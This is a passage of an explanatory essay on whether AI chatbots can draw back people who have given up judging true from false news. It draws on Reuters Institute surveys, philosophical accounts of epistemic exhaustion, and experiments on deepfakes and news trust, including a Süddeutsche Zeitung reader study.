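# Can AI assistants draw back people who have given up on sorting truth from fabrication?

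## What epistemic withdrawal is, and what would count as reversing it

Epistemic withdrawal means giving up on finding out which reports are true ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). Someone who has withdrawn may still see a lot of news, but they no longer compare accounts, ask where a video came from, wait for confirmation, or decide whom to believe.

The worry is greatest in an information crisis, a period when false or unverified claims spread faster than they can be checked, usually around a war, attack, disaster or election. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, worsens the problem by making fabrications easy to produce. According to *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), the work of verification then falls to institutions such as newsrooms, courts and election authorities. When these institutions fall behind, readers have to check claims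 themselves, and some decide not to.

People can also have the same technology do the checking for them. An AI intermediary is a chatbot, or an AI-written summary on a search page, that a person consults about what happened or what is true instead of going to the sources. Asking one takes a few seconds. It is not obvious whether this brings people back to informed judgment or makes it more comfortable not to judge, and the evidence is hard to interpret without first separating several things that are usually treated as one.

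### Avoiding, missing, doubting and giving up

Epistemic withdrawal is giving up the effort to judge what is true, and it can happen to people who see any amount of news. News avoidance is deliberately staying away from news, some or all of the time. Low news consumption is seeing little news, whatever the reason. A person with two jobs and a newborn may see almost none without having decided to avoid it. Blanket doubt is rejecting true and false reports alike.

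Doubting everything and giving up are the hardest pair to tell apart. Given twenty headlines, half of them true, someone who doubts everything will mark all twenty as false. Someone who has withdrawn has stopped reaching verdicts and would more likely guess or shrug. A person who has withdrawn needs a reason to ask in the first place, whereas a doubter needs a reason to trust some source and will see an AI assistant as one more to distrust.

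*I'll Hear About It Eventually* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes two young Americans whose habits show that avoiding news, distrusting outlets and giving up on finding things out don't always go together. Didi Ogba, who works in finance in New York, stopped following the news because it made her anxious. She assumes she will hear anything important from her mother, a friend or TikTok. Rachel Lewis, a social media manager in North Carolina, has little trust in her local outlets and finds it "so much work" to tell whether an article is real or AI-written. But when she wanted sidewalks built in her neighborhood, she searched her town's Reddit forum, learned that the city had a pedestrian planning committee, and started going to its meetings. Ogba clearly avoids the news, but this leaves open how carefully she weighs what she sees on TikTok. Lewis has given up on some news outlets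 but still tries to find things out.

### What the surveys measure

Of these four, news avoidance has the best data. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, publishes an annual survey called the Digital News Report. For the 2026 edition, YouGov polled almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and 42% said they sometimes or often avoid the news (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026). The figure was 29% in 2017, when the institute first asked.

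The institute also sorts people by how often they follow news and how interested they are in it. "Casual users", who typically look at news once a week and have little or no interest in it, grew from 16% of respondents in 2021 to 25% in 2026. Casual use is much closer to low news consumption than to avoidance.

People mostly say they avoid news because of how it makes them feel. In 2025, 39% cited its effect on their mood, 31% felt overwhelmed, 30% saw too much coverage of conflict and 20% felt powerless to act, according to *Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025*. Press Gazette's *News avoidance at record levels as four in ten worn out* reported that 39% felt "worn out" by the amount of news in 2024, up from 28% in 2019. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) describes low trust and avoidance as closely connected.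 It also separates consistent avoiders, who tend to have little interest in news and less education, from selective avoiders, who limit their news to protect themselves. Trust has since fallen to 37% in 2026, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015.

None of this measures epistemic withdrawal. The 42% comes from the question "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?", which is not about truth. Someone who skips war coverage at bedtime but reads three newspapers on Sunday can honestly answer yes, while someone who scrolls all day and no longer cares which clips are real can answer no. Mitali Mukherjee, the institute's director, described avoidance in Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) as "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour".

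Year-to-year changes in the figure point the same way. Two of the biggest increases in 2026 were in Denmark (up 7 points) and Norway (up 9), in a part of Europe where trust in news is comparatively high. The institute attributes the increases to the crisis over Greenland, which escalated during the survey, and in Norway also to heavy coverage of two royal scandals. People there had probably grown tired of these stories. It seems unlikely that about a tenth of Norwegians lost the ability or the will to tell true from false within a year.

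Avoiders also see more news than the word suggests. Benjamin Toff, a journalism scholar at the University of Minnesota who has written a book on the subject, told CJR that most of them still take in news regularly, much of it secondhand from friends, family or Facebook. He pointed out that a person has to run into news often to keep actively avoiding it. But Tobitt (2026) notes in *News publishing trends for 2026* that the survey runs online, so it probably misses many of the people who are most cut off.

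### Three accounts of giving up

Nobody has counted the people who have withdrawn, so the thinking about them has come mainly from essays and philosophy. The best-known label, "reality apathy", goes back to Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who had warned about online misinformation before the 2016 US election. *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018), a BuzzFeed News profile of Ovadya, introduced the term to a wide readership. Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis says something much worse* summarized the idea: people who find they cannot tell real from fake eventually "just give up". Ovadya's own essay, *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (2018), asked which does more damage to a civilization, everyone believing lies or no one believing anything.

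This was a forecast, based on evidence that tools for forging audio and video were getting better. Ovadya's remedies also mostly addressed the supply of fakes, such as monitoring what circulates and building systems to prove when and where someone shot a video. But Ovadya doubted that labeling something as forged would be enough, because the label has to change how people form beliefs. A chatbot's verdict is a kind of label, so it can also fail to change them.

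The term "reality apathy" has since broadened. *Digital Threats to Democracy* (2020), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it as the perception that making a positive difference in the world is too hard, and includes numbness at distant suffering. Some experts the project interviewed did expect people to give up on sorting true from false online. But the wider definition also covers people who know what is true and despair of changing it, and a fact-checking tool will do little for them.

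Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, defended a form of giving up in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a lightly edited version of a 2013 post. When young, Alexander read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right, then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when Alexander sampled other cranks, who were all convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that, in ancient history at least, his sense of being convinced was worth nothing. His solution is to believe the archaeology professors and refuse to be argued out of it.

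By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after you hear an argument for it equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the chance of hearing such a convincing argument if the claim is true and divided by the chance of hearing one if it is false. If false claims come with arguments just as good as those for true ones, the two chances are equal and the odds don't change, so it is correct to ignore the argument. Alexander thinks most people are in this position most of the time and calls their stubbornness a "social safety valve", while granting that only people without it will ever discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

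The weakness in Alexander's approach is its reliance on the professors. He stops weighing arguments but still has a view about who is likely to be right, and defers to them. This is delegated judgment, accepting another's verdict instead of weighing the evidence oneself, and it requires an epistemic authority, a person, institution or system whose word others accept as a reason to believe. Such authorities exist for the Bronze Age and have had a century to argue things out, but there may be none in the first hours after a missile strike.

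Mark Satta, a philosopher at Wayne State University, defines epistemic exhaustion in *Epistemic Exhaustion and the Retention of Power* (2024) as mental fatigue from trying to settle, keep or communicate one's beliefs when conditions make this especially taxing. A typical case is answering someone who rattles off a dozen dubious claims, because each takes seconds to make and real research to refute. Studying for a hard exam is not typical, because the subject itself is hard for nearly everyone. Satta cites a rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes about ten times the energy of producing it. He calls the society-wide equivalent epistemic chaos, in which there is a glut of conflicting claims and no widely accepted authority to sort them out.

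Satta lists four common responses. Some people become more partisan and trust their own side's story. Some become skeptics, like a voter he quotes who, faced with so much biased information, had concluded that "no one believes anything". Some disengage, and others keep trying despite being tired. His distinction between skepticism and disengagement matches the one drawn above between blanket doubt and withdrawal, since a disengaged person can think the answers are out there and still stop looking because it takes too much effort. Satta does not regard any of these responses as good or bad in itself. It is sensible to disengage from a bullshitter, for example, but not from experts. Disengagement also need not be permanent. The writer Reni Eddo-Lodge announced that she would no longer talk to white people about race, but some years later she was spending most of her time doing so, having decided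 that her goals made it worth the effort.

On Satta's account, withdrawal resembles weighing benefits against drawbacks, so people may reverse it if the drawbacks change. An attitude of apathy would be harder to shift.

### Levy's objection

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the claim that people are losing interest in truth is mostly wrong. Surveys seem to show that millions of people believe absurd things, but in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, not Our Attitude Toward Truth, that Matters* (2023), he argues that many of the answers are insincere. He describes an experiment in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was bigger. Obama's was obviously bigger, but some Trump voters chose the Trump photograph. Better-educated Republicans did so more often, presumably because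 they recognized the picture and knew which answer supported their side.

Levy traces the remaining, sincere false beliefs to misplaced trust. People learn almost everything they know about climate, vaccines or foreign wars from others. They judge this testimony by the source's track record and expertise, whether it shares their values, and whether most others agree with it. When interested parties have counterfeited these cues, someone who applies them properly will end up with false beliefs through no failure of reasoning. Levy calls such a setting epistemically polluted. He concludes that lessons in critical thinking will help little, whereas better cues could change minds "almost at once". Getting people to trust a reliable source again is the difficult part, especially when others are working to prevent it.

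The Reuters Institute's data give Levy some support. In its 2026 survey, 62% said they worried about what is real and fake online, which apathetic people would be unlikely to report. When its 2025 survey asked how people would check a claim they thought might be false, 38% named news outlets they trust, 35% official sources, 33% search engines and 25% fact-checkers, compared with 14% for social media. However, these answers are only what people say they would do, and Levy's own argument is a good reason not to take survey answers at face value.

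Levy's argument is also about people who believe the wrong things, though it extends fairly naturally to people who have stopped trying. If the cues are so corrupted that nobody looks trustworthy, people have no one to defer to, which is what Satta calls epistemic chaos. Levy and Satta both think the problem lies in people's surroundings. If they are right, something that made reliable answers easy to get and recognize should bring many people back. But if reality apathy is a real loss of interest, it would not, because those people would never ask.

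### Three conditions for reversal

An AI intermediary reverses epistemic withdrawal only if withdrawn people use it (uptake), come to believe more truths and fewer falsehoods (better beliefs), and return to consulting sources and judging for themselves (renewed engagement). Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

Uptake requires that people who have given up on sorting truth from fabrication use the chatbot. A popular, accurate chatbot can still miss them if its users already follow the news closely, as many do according to the 2026 figures. Similarly, experiments that pay volunteers to discuss a rumor with a chatbot can measure the conversation's effect, but not whether someone who has stopped caring would ever start one.

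A person can come to believe fewer false claims without getting better at telling them from true ones. Suppose someone sees ten true and ten false headlines, and believes six of the true ones and four of the false ones. After a month with an assistant, she believes three of the true ones and one of the false ones. Her false beliefs have fallen by three quarters. But discernment is the ability to believe true items more than false ones, and a simple measure of it is the share of true items she believes minus the share of false ones. That gap was 20 percentage points before (60% minus 40%) and is still 20 points (30% minus 10%), so she has only become more suspicious. A tool that lowers belief in everything may be pushing people from withdrawal into blanket doubt.

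Renewed engagement is the condition that people are most likely to dispute, since a reliable assistant can seem to make weighing evidence unnecessary. Levy writes that rational agents do not "do their own research"; they defer. Nobody needs to check everything, and Alexander's essay is a fair warning about what happens to amateurs who try. But deferring well takes some judgment, because a person has to keep noticing Levy's cues, such as track record and agreement among experts. Someone who accepts whatever a single assistant tells her cannot find out when it goes wrong and has no fallback when it is unavailable. The condition therefore requires only that she sometimes open the source, compare one account with another, and be able to tell true from false reasonably well without the AI. This unaided judgment can decline while the beliefs she holds with the AI's help improve. A person can also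 go back to reading and weighing evidence energetically and, like the young Alexander, fall for Velikovsky.

### Why an assistant might help, and why it might not

If people stop checking claims because it takes too much effort for too little return, as Satta suggests, an assistant that traces a claim in seconds could help by making checking easier. This would partly offset the ten-to-one advantage of people who make things up. An assistant can also address the exact point that puzzles someone, at a level they can follow, for as many questions as they have. That could matter most to under-35s, who are much more likely than older people to say that news is too hard to follow. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to make news easier to understand outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 7 percentage points.

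The same survey found a larger balance, 18 points, expecting AI to make news less trustworthy, and only 20% in 2026 said they trust answers from AI chatbots. Low trust limits uptake, but it may also protect people, because the main reason to expect harm is that people accept answers passively. Someone who has withdrawn has stopped checking claims, and there is little reason to think she will start by checking a chatbot's confident answers. Even among people who already use chatbots for news, only 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original source, and the real share may well be lower. Satta's partisans show how readily tired people adopt a ready-made account. Alexander's reasoning applies here too, since a reader learns nothing from finding a system persuasive if it can argue fluently for false claims as well as true ones. She could learn from its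 record of being right, but she would have to keep track of that record.

The two cases usually look much the same, because in both a person asks a question, gets a correct answer and believes it. They differ when the assistant is wrong, or when the person has to judge something without it. Someone who has put the effort she saved into looking at sources has some chance of catching the error, while someone who has spent it elsewhere will believe the mistake as easily as she believed the correct answers.

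## A German newspaper's experiment on whether fake images drive readers away

The fear behind "reality apathy" is that people who find out how bad they are at spotting fakes will stop bothering with news. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues tested something close to this on readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a Munich daily. They gave thousands of readers a quiz on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones, which nearly everyone failed, and then tracked whether those readers came back to the paper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025) reports that these readers came back slightly more often than a comparison group, even though they trusted the SZ slightly less.

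Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, had the idea while reading about deepfakes in 2024. If trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", he told Nieman Lab, in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. Newspapers would benefit if this were true, and one of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at SZ. But the team registered its main outcomes before the experiment began, in Campante (2025), *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, which limits the scope for picking flattering results afterwards.

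### The quiz and its effects

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ recruited 17,199 people by emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up to 1% of its website's visitors. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and asked whether the left, the right, both or neither was made by AI. The control quiz used the same real photographs, but replaced each AI image with the original photograph that the researchers had altered to make it, and asked in which countries the photographs were taken. Both groups spent about four minutes answering questions about news pictures, but only the AI quiz group had to think about AI.

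Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) updated the analysis in slides of the same title for a July 2026 conference. People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with 88.4% in the control group and the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. Of the roughly 8,500 people who took the AI quiz, more than 3,000 got none of the three questions right, and only about 200 got all three.

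The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). That is a large effect for a four-minute quiz, especially as most readers were already near the top of the scale. Trust fell for every outlet in the survey: SZ, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid Bild, X, Instagram and TikTok.

The 2025 abstract puts the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations and the 2026 slides put it at 0.05, probably because the first figure is for an index of several outlets and the second is for single outlets. The slides' tables imply a fall of 0.04 to 0.07 for each outlet and about 0.09 for a combined index. By either figure, the fall was small. Average trust in SZ was 2.91 out of 3 in the control group, and the AI quiz lowered it by about 0.02, which is equivalent to one reader in fifty moving down one step.

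The researchers could link the survey to browsing and subscription records for about 6,000 people. They compared how each group's visits changed after the quiz. In the first three days, daily visits rose 2.5% more in the AI group, or about one extra visit a day for every nine readers. The gain then faded. Price (2025) writes in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, a summary for a publishers' trade body, that it lasted more than two weeks. But when Campante and colleagues looked at each five-day block separately, the gain was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the first five days.

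The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, roughly 4% of the control group had cancelled, compared with 3% of the AI group. That difference of about 1.1 percentage points means nearly a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues estimate that it is worth €456,000 a year to the paper, but in the experiment it came to about three dozen subscriptions. It is also a little odd that a short quiz would affect cancellations months after its effect on visits had gone, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

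The researchers checked several more ordinary explanations. The extra visits were mostly to political and economic news, with no change for sport. They did not come through social media, and the readers did not click on more articles about AI. People who found the AI quiz hard accounted for most of the increase, but people who found the control quiz hard did not change their behavior, so the embarrassment of failing a quiz probably isn't the cause. However, readers were not randomly assigned to find the quiz hard, so those who struggled may have differed in other ways.

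### Why demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, but each outlet's reports contain some noise, measured by their variance (how widely they scatter around the truth). Demand for an outlet falls as its noise rises. If AI fakes added the same amount of noise, Δ, to every outlet, demand for a quality paper would fall. But a trustworthy paper can catch some of the fakes, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the paper filters out more fakes.

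Suppose the newspaper starts with noise of 1 and a social media feed with noise of 3. Fakes arrive with Δ = 2, and the newspaper's α is 0.25. The newspaper's noise rises by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, to 1.5, while the feed's rises by 2, to 5. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, but they also have more reason to choose it, because the gap in noise between it and the feed has grown from 2 to 3.5.

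This works only if the newspaper filters well enough. With α = 1, its noise would rise to 3 and the feed's to 5. The gap would still be 2, but the newspaper would have gone from a third as noisy as the feed to three-fifths as noisy. If readers compare the two by ratio, the newspaper gains in this example only when α is below a third. At α = 0.5, its noise would be 2, or two-fifths of the feed's, so its relative advantage would have shrunk.

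The model describes people who want accurate signals and are choosing where to get them. Someone close to giving up can also choose to read nothing, and fakes do not make that option any worse. Suppose she will tolerate noise of at most 1.2. She would have read the paper before the fakes arrived, but now she will read neither the paper nor the feed. The same rise in noise can therefore move one reader from the feed to the paper and drive another away from both.

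The same reasoning could apply to an AI assistant. If it filtered out nearly all the fakes, its noise might stay low enough for someone who had lost patience with every other source. If it repeated whatever was circulating, its noise would rise with everyone else's, and that person would have no more reason to consult it than their feed.

### Who came back

About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and the rest were visiting a serious newspaper's website. Nearly half were 60 or older. People who have stopped following the news are unlikely to be in this sample, so the experiment can at best study withdrawal by comparing more and less engaged readers.

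| Readers | Average visits a day | Extra visits a day after the AI quiz | Extra subscriptions kept after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy readers | 11.5 | +0.26 | +1.5 points* |
| Light readers | 0.35 | 0.00* | +0.4 points* |
| Less interested in politics | 4.0 | +0.14 | +1.7 points |
| More interested in politics | 5.5 | +0.05* | +0.9 points* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.*

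The gain in visits came from heavy readers. Light readers' concern about disinformation rose by the same amount as heavy readers' (0.31 standard deviations), but they did not visit more. This result matters most for withdrawal, and it fits the worry that alarm increases visits only among people who already read often.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Light readers visited about once every three days, so a 2.5% rise would be less than one extra visit per reader every three months, and the margin of error was several times larger than that. The data can rule out a large increase in light readers' visits, but they cannot show that light readers responded less relative to how often they usually visited.

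The pattern is reversed when readers are split by interest in politics. Those who had shown less interest in political stories became more concerned than those who had shown more, visited more and kept more subscriptions. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the response does not depend on being a news enthusiast. But the gap in visits between the two groups could be due to chance, and the study's registration planned to compare heavy and light readers but did not mention interest in politics. The less interested readers also visited SZ four times a day, so they were far from having withdrawn from the news.

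Even for the readers who came back, visits are only part of renewed engagement. The experiment did not measure whether they compared accounts or got better at spotting fakes. Having just learned that they could not judge photographs themselves, they seem instead to have turned to editors who might. Levy would regard that as sensible, given the newspaper's track record.

The alarm does not seem to have lasted. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference between the treatment and control groups in concern or trust. Concern was only 0.017 standard deviations lower in the AI group. Trust in SZ among these respondents averaged 2.997 out of 3, so they were exceptionally loyal readers. One unpleasant experience of their own limits does not seem to make people like these cynical. But a single quiz does not reproduce the situation of a reader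 who runs into fakes every day during a war.

### When learning about fakes produces only doubt

Other experiments have found the decline in trust but not the return to a trusted source. The oldest evidence comes from Vaccari and Chadwick, who warned in *Deepfakes are here* of a spiral in which fakes lead to uncertainty, then distrust, then a cynicism that makes people careless about what they share.

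In a 2020 experiment, 2,005 British people watched one of three cuts of a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Two short cuts left out the ending, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. The short cuts left more people unsure whether Obama had really said it, but did not fool more people than the full video. After the short cuts, 35% and 37% answered "I don't know", against 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

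The spiral relies on the last link, from uncertainty to lower trust, which is weak because the researchers randomized the videos but not the uncertainty. People who say "I don't know" may differ from others in ways that also make them less trusting. The combined direct and indirect effect of the deceptive videos was to lower average trust by about 0.01 on a four-point scale, which is too little to tell from zero. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that fakes cause uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that the uncertainty turns into cynicism.

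*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the experiments published in 2025, lists later studies with similar results. In one, seeing deepfakes of public figures changed how people perceived real information about them.

The clearest case of blanket doubt comes from Canada. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, randomly assigned 897 adults to watch a two-minute video on making political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, a similar video on making art with the same tools, or no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, each a headline with a picture. Four were true and four were AI fabrications.

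The disinformation video raised the odds that viewers called an item fake by 16%, so someone who would otherwise have rejected half the items would reject about 54%. Viewers became more suspicious of true and false items alike. They scored 0.14 on a standard measure of telling the two apart, where zero means no ability, compared with 0.12 among people who watched nothing. Most viewers said the video scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe".

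The effect was small, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers calculated each person's overall leaning toward "fake" instead of counting individual answers. But the pattern matches the earlier example of the woman whose false beliefs fell while her discernment stayed at 20 points. It also helps explain the German result, because the Canadians had to judge items one by one with nothing to fall back on, while SZ readers who had doubts could open a newspaper they already paid for.

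Where do people go when they have no such newspaper? Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Fake News!*, expected that some would turn to AI. They had 637 American adults read a short story about a health crisis in a fictional town. In some versions the news media spread falsehoods about it, by accident or on purpose, and in others they reported it accurately. A control group read about a harvest festival instead. Everyone then said how often they intended to get news from various sources in the coming week.

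People who read that traditional media had spread falsehoods planned to use those media less than people who read that the media had been accurate. Their difference from the festival group was smaller and could be due to chance. Reading about falsehoods did not make people plan to use AI more. On a seven-point scale, intended use of AI for news averaged 2.65 and 2.75 in the two falsehood groups, and 3.11 in the festival group. Rasul and colleagues interpret this as cynicism spreading from one source to the next. However, people who read about accurate media averaged only 2.57, so something about the health-crisis story, rather than the falsehoods in it, may have lowered interest in AI. These are also stated intentions, from a single question that grouped ChatGPT with voice assistants such as Siri. Still, the study shows that losing faith in the news did not by itself make people more inclined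 to use AI, which is a bad sign for uptake.

Hearing about misinformation can raise trust in newspapers, depending on who is blamed for it. Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (2024) reported that Americans who read headlines about misinformation trusted the media slightly more than those who read election headlines or none. In a second, nationally representative study of 2,118 people, a reminder that misinformation was in the news lowered trust in social media and raised trust in print. It also lowered participants' estimate of how much print news is misinformation, from 30.3% to 27.6%.

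Thorson's explanation is that news stories about misinformation mostly blame social media, which reminds people why they value journalists who check things. The SZ quiz instead showed people, without blaming anyone, that they had failed to tell real images from fake ones, and fake photographs can appear anywhere, including in a good newspaper. This may be why trust in SZ fell slightly while trust in American print rose.

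The lessons that come with a warning also seem to matter. The Canadian video showed what AI could do but gave no advice on spotting what it makes. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans: written tips, pictures showing the telltale signs, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes the images. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, without making them more suspicious of the real ones. So teaching people about fakes need not make them doubt everything, at least when they learn a skill they can use. That skill may go out of date as image generators improve and the telltale signs change.

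The SZ team has since tried something similar on a much larger scale. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) is a registered trial with about 150,000 subscribers, up from the 100,000 first planned. A third were to be emailed an article on recognizing deepfake videos, with a quiz that pointed out what to look for after each question. Another third were to be emailed a link to an ordinary SZ story, to separate the effect of the article from that of getting an email, and the last third was to get no email. The trial ran in the autumn of 2025, and the registry lists it as completed, but the July 2026 slides contain no results from it. Its registered outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so even a clear success would not show whether readers had become better at telling real videos from fake ones.

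## Who asks chatbots about the news, and who trusts them

The Süddeutsche Zeitung readers who visited more often after failing the quiz were returning to a newspaper they already paid for. People who have drifted away from every outlet have no news habit to return to, and a chatbot can help them only if they start using one. Several surveys now cover both news habits and the use of chatbots for news. In most of them, the people who ask chatbots about the news already follow it closely, although there are some signs of interest beyond that group.

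### Why a chatbot might suit people who avoid news

*Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, a German survey, provides the most direct evidence. It starts from three things a chatbot can do that a newspaper can't: tailor each answer to the person asking, let them ask follow-up questions, and handle news in the same place as recipes and homework.

Chatbots could remove several reasons for staying away from news. Someone who finds war coverage upsetting can ask for the day's events without it, or read a short summary and stop there. Someone who can't follow a story can ask who the people in it are. A reader who thinks journalists are biased may accept the same facts from a machine, since people often see machines as more neutral than humans. Anyone who already has a chatbot open at work can get the news there.

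A chatbot gives news only when someone asks for it, but many people with little interest in politics see news only because it turns up in a social media feed. Typing a question takes more effort than skimming a website, and it requires some knowledge, since a person who has never heard of a scandal can't ask about it. The researchers therefore thought that chatbots might do more for people who deliberately avoid news, many of whom are interested but worn out, than for people who see little news because they don't care about it.

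People who have given up on judging what is true don't fit neatly into either group. Someone scrolling past a doubtful video of an explosion already has a question to ask, and she can paste the clip into a chatbot without knowing anything about the war, but she lacks a reason to bother.

### What the German survey found

In the two weeks before the European Parliament election of 9 June 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,461 people aged 16 and over. The sample matched Germany's online population in age, gender, education and state of residence. Of the respondents, 608 (about 44% after weighting) used generative AI. They rated how often they used it for general political information, as a substitute for news, and for information about the election, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often").

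Most of them hardly did. For general political information, the most common of the three uses, 63.5% answered "never" and 1.4% "very often".

The researchers then compared two groups with the rest. Low news consumers were those whose average use of 15 sources, from television to friends and family, was more than one standard deviation below the mean. High avoiders answered 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether they had been actively trying to avoid news lately.

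| AI users (number) | Political information | Substitute for news | Election information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low news consumption (95) | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Average or high news consumption (513) | 1.75 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| High news avoidance (117) | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| Low or average news avoidance (491) | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.51 |

Low consumers used AI less for all three purposes, and the gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Avoiders used it slightly more than other people, but this difference could be due to chance. For political information the p-value was 0.286, which means that a gap at least this large would appear in about 29% of samples if avoiders and others used AI equally often.

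The survey included only 117 avoiders, so it can't rule out a difference between them and other people. The margin of error runs from about 0.1 points less use than other people to about 0.36 points more, and the top of that range is nearly as large as the gap between low consumers and everyone else (0.44). The survey is fairly good evidence that chatbots were not reaching people who see little news, but weak evidence either way about people who avoid it.

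Averages like these can't show why low consumers use AI less, so the researchers ran regressions to estimate the gap between low consumers and other people who are similar in traits such as age, education, political interest, trust in the media and attitude to AI. The gap for political information shrank from 0.44 points to 0.13, small enough to be due to chance. The gap for election information shrank from 0.47 to 0.17 but remained statistically significant.

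Political interest and trust in the media were the strongest predictors. Each extra point of interest, on a five-point scale, went with 0.27 points more use of AI for political information, and each extra point of trust went with 0.39 more. Low consumers seem to ask chatbots about politics less mainly because they are less interested in politics and trust the media less. Seeing little news may not be much of an obstacle in itself. But that doesn't make them any likelier to ask. The regression compares low consumers with people equally interested in politics, but low consumers usually lack that interest, so the unadjusted gap better predicts what they will do.

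In this sample, people who distrusted the media used AI for politics less, which goes against the idea that people who lose faith in journalists will turn to machines. This fits the American experiment by Rasul and colleagues, in which reading about a dishonest press did not make people more inclined to get news from AI. The way the researchers measured trust may partly explain the sample's result. Their score averages answers about six outlets as different as the public broadcaster ARD and the tabloid Bild, so people with high scores may just be trusting people, who would trust a chatbot too.

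People who felt a strong duty to stay informed used AI for politics less than equally interested people who didn't. This surprised the researchers, because people with a sense of duty normally follow the news more. The researchers suggest that a chatbot, which selects and digests the news for its user, appeals less to people who think they should do that work themselves. They also suggest that once the analysis accounts for interest, what remains of duty may be mostly pressure or guilt. The typical user was curious about politics but felt no obligation to follow the news, and so was quite different from someone who has lost interest altogether.

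The survey also gives some reason to doubt that chatbots will replace journalism. The 94 heaviest users of AI for news drew on an average of 4.5 of the six kinds of journalistic source the researchers listed, compared with 3.0 for other AI users.

These findings rely on what people reported at a single point in time, so they cannot show cause and effect. They also leave out people who did not use AI. June 2024 is a long time ago for this technology, so the main question is whether the pattern has lasted.

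### Who used chatbots for news in 2026

More people now use chatbots for news, but use still seems to be most common among those who already follow it closely. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of this year's Digital News Report, puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call chatbots their main source of news. Among "news lovers", who follow news most often and with the most interest, 18% use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7% of people who get news just once a day. Weekly use is 19% among people who are extremely interested in news and 7% among those who are not very interested.

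Most people who use chatbots for news are not news lovers. According to the Reuters Institute, news lovers make up 38% of these users and 22% of all respondents. The figures imply that roughly 8% of people who are not news lovers use a chatbot for news each week, about the same share as in the whole population a year earlier. Chatbots are also reaching less interested people, but more slowly, and those people are a growing share of the public.

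In the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Young users are also more likely to ask for help understanding a story. In the 2025 data, 48% of chatbot news users aged 18 to 24 had done so, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over, according to the Reuters Institute's *Understanding young news audiences at a time of rapid change*. Getting help to understand a story is one of the routes back to news that the German researchers had in mind, and it appears to work for some people.

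Growth has been uneven between countries. Tobitt reported that use of chatbots for news doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and in Greece, to 12%, but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom. France and Germany saw no increase either. The polling organization Pew reports slightly higher American figures because it asks a looser question. In 2025, 9% of US adults told Pew that they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16% said rarely and 75% said never (Pew Research Center, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). The share has risen since, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026).

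At least 60% of Greeks say they sometimes or often avoid the news, one of the highest rates in the survey, yet chatbot use in Greece doubled in a year. National averages can't show whether the new users are people fed up with the news who have found another way in, and they could just as well be the Greeks who follow the news most. The institute's explanation is that chatbots for news do well in countries where people already get their news through search engines, social media and aggregators, and badly where people go straight to news outlets.

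### Where people turn when they doubt something

Weekly news use is an imperfect measure of uptake, because someone could ignore the news all week and still ask a chatbot about one alarming video. A few survey questions cover situations closer to that one.

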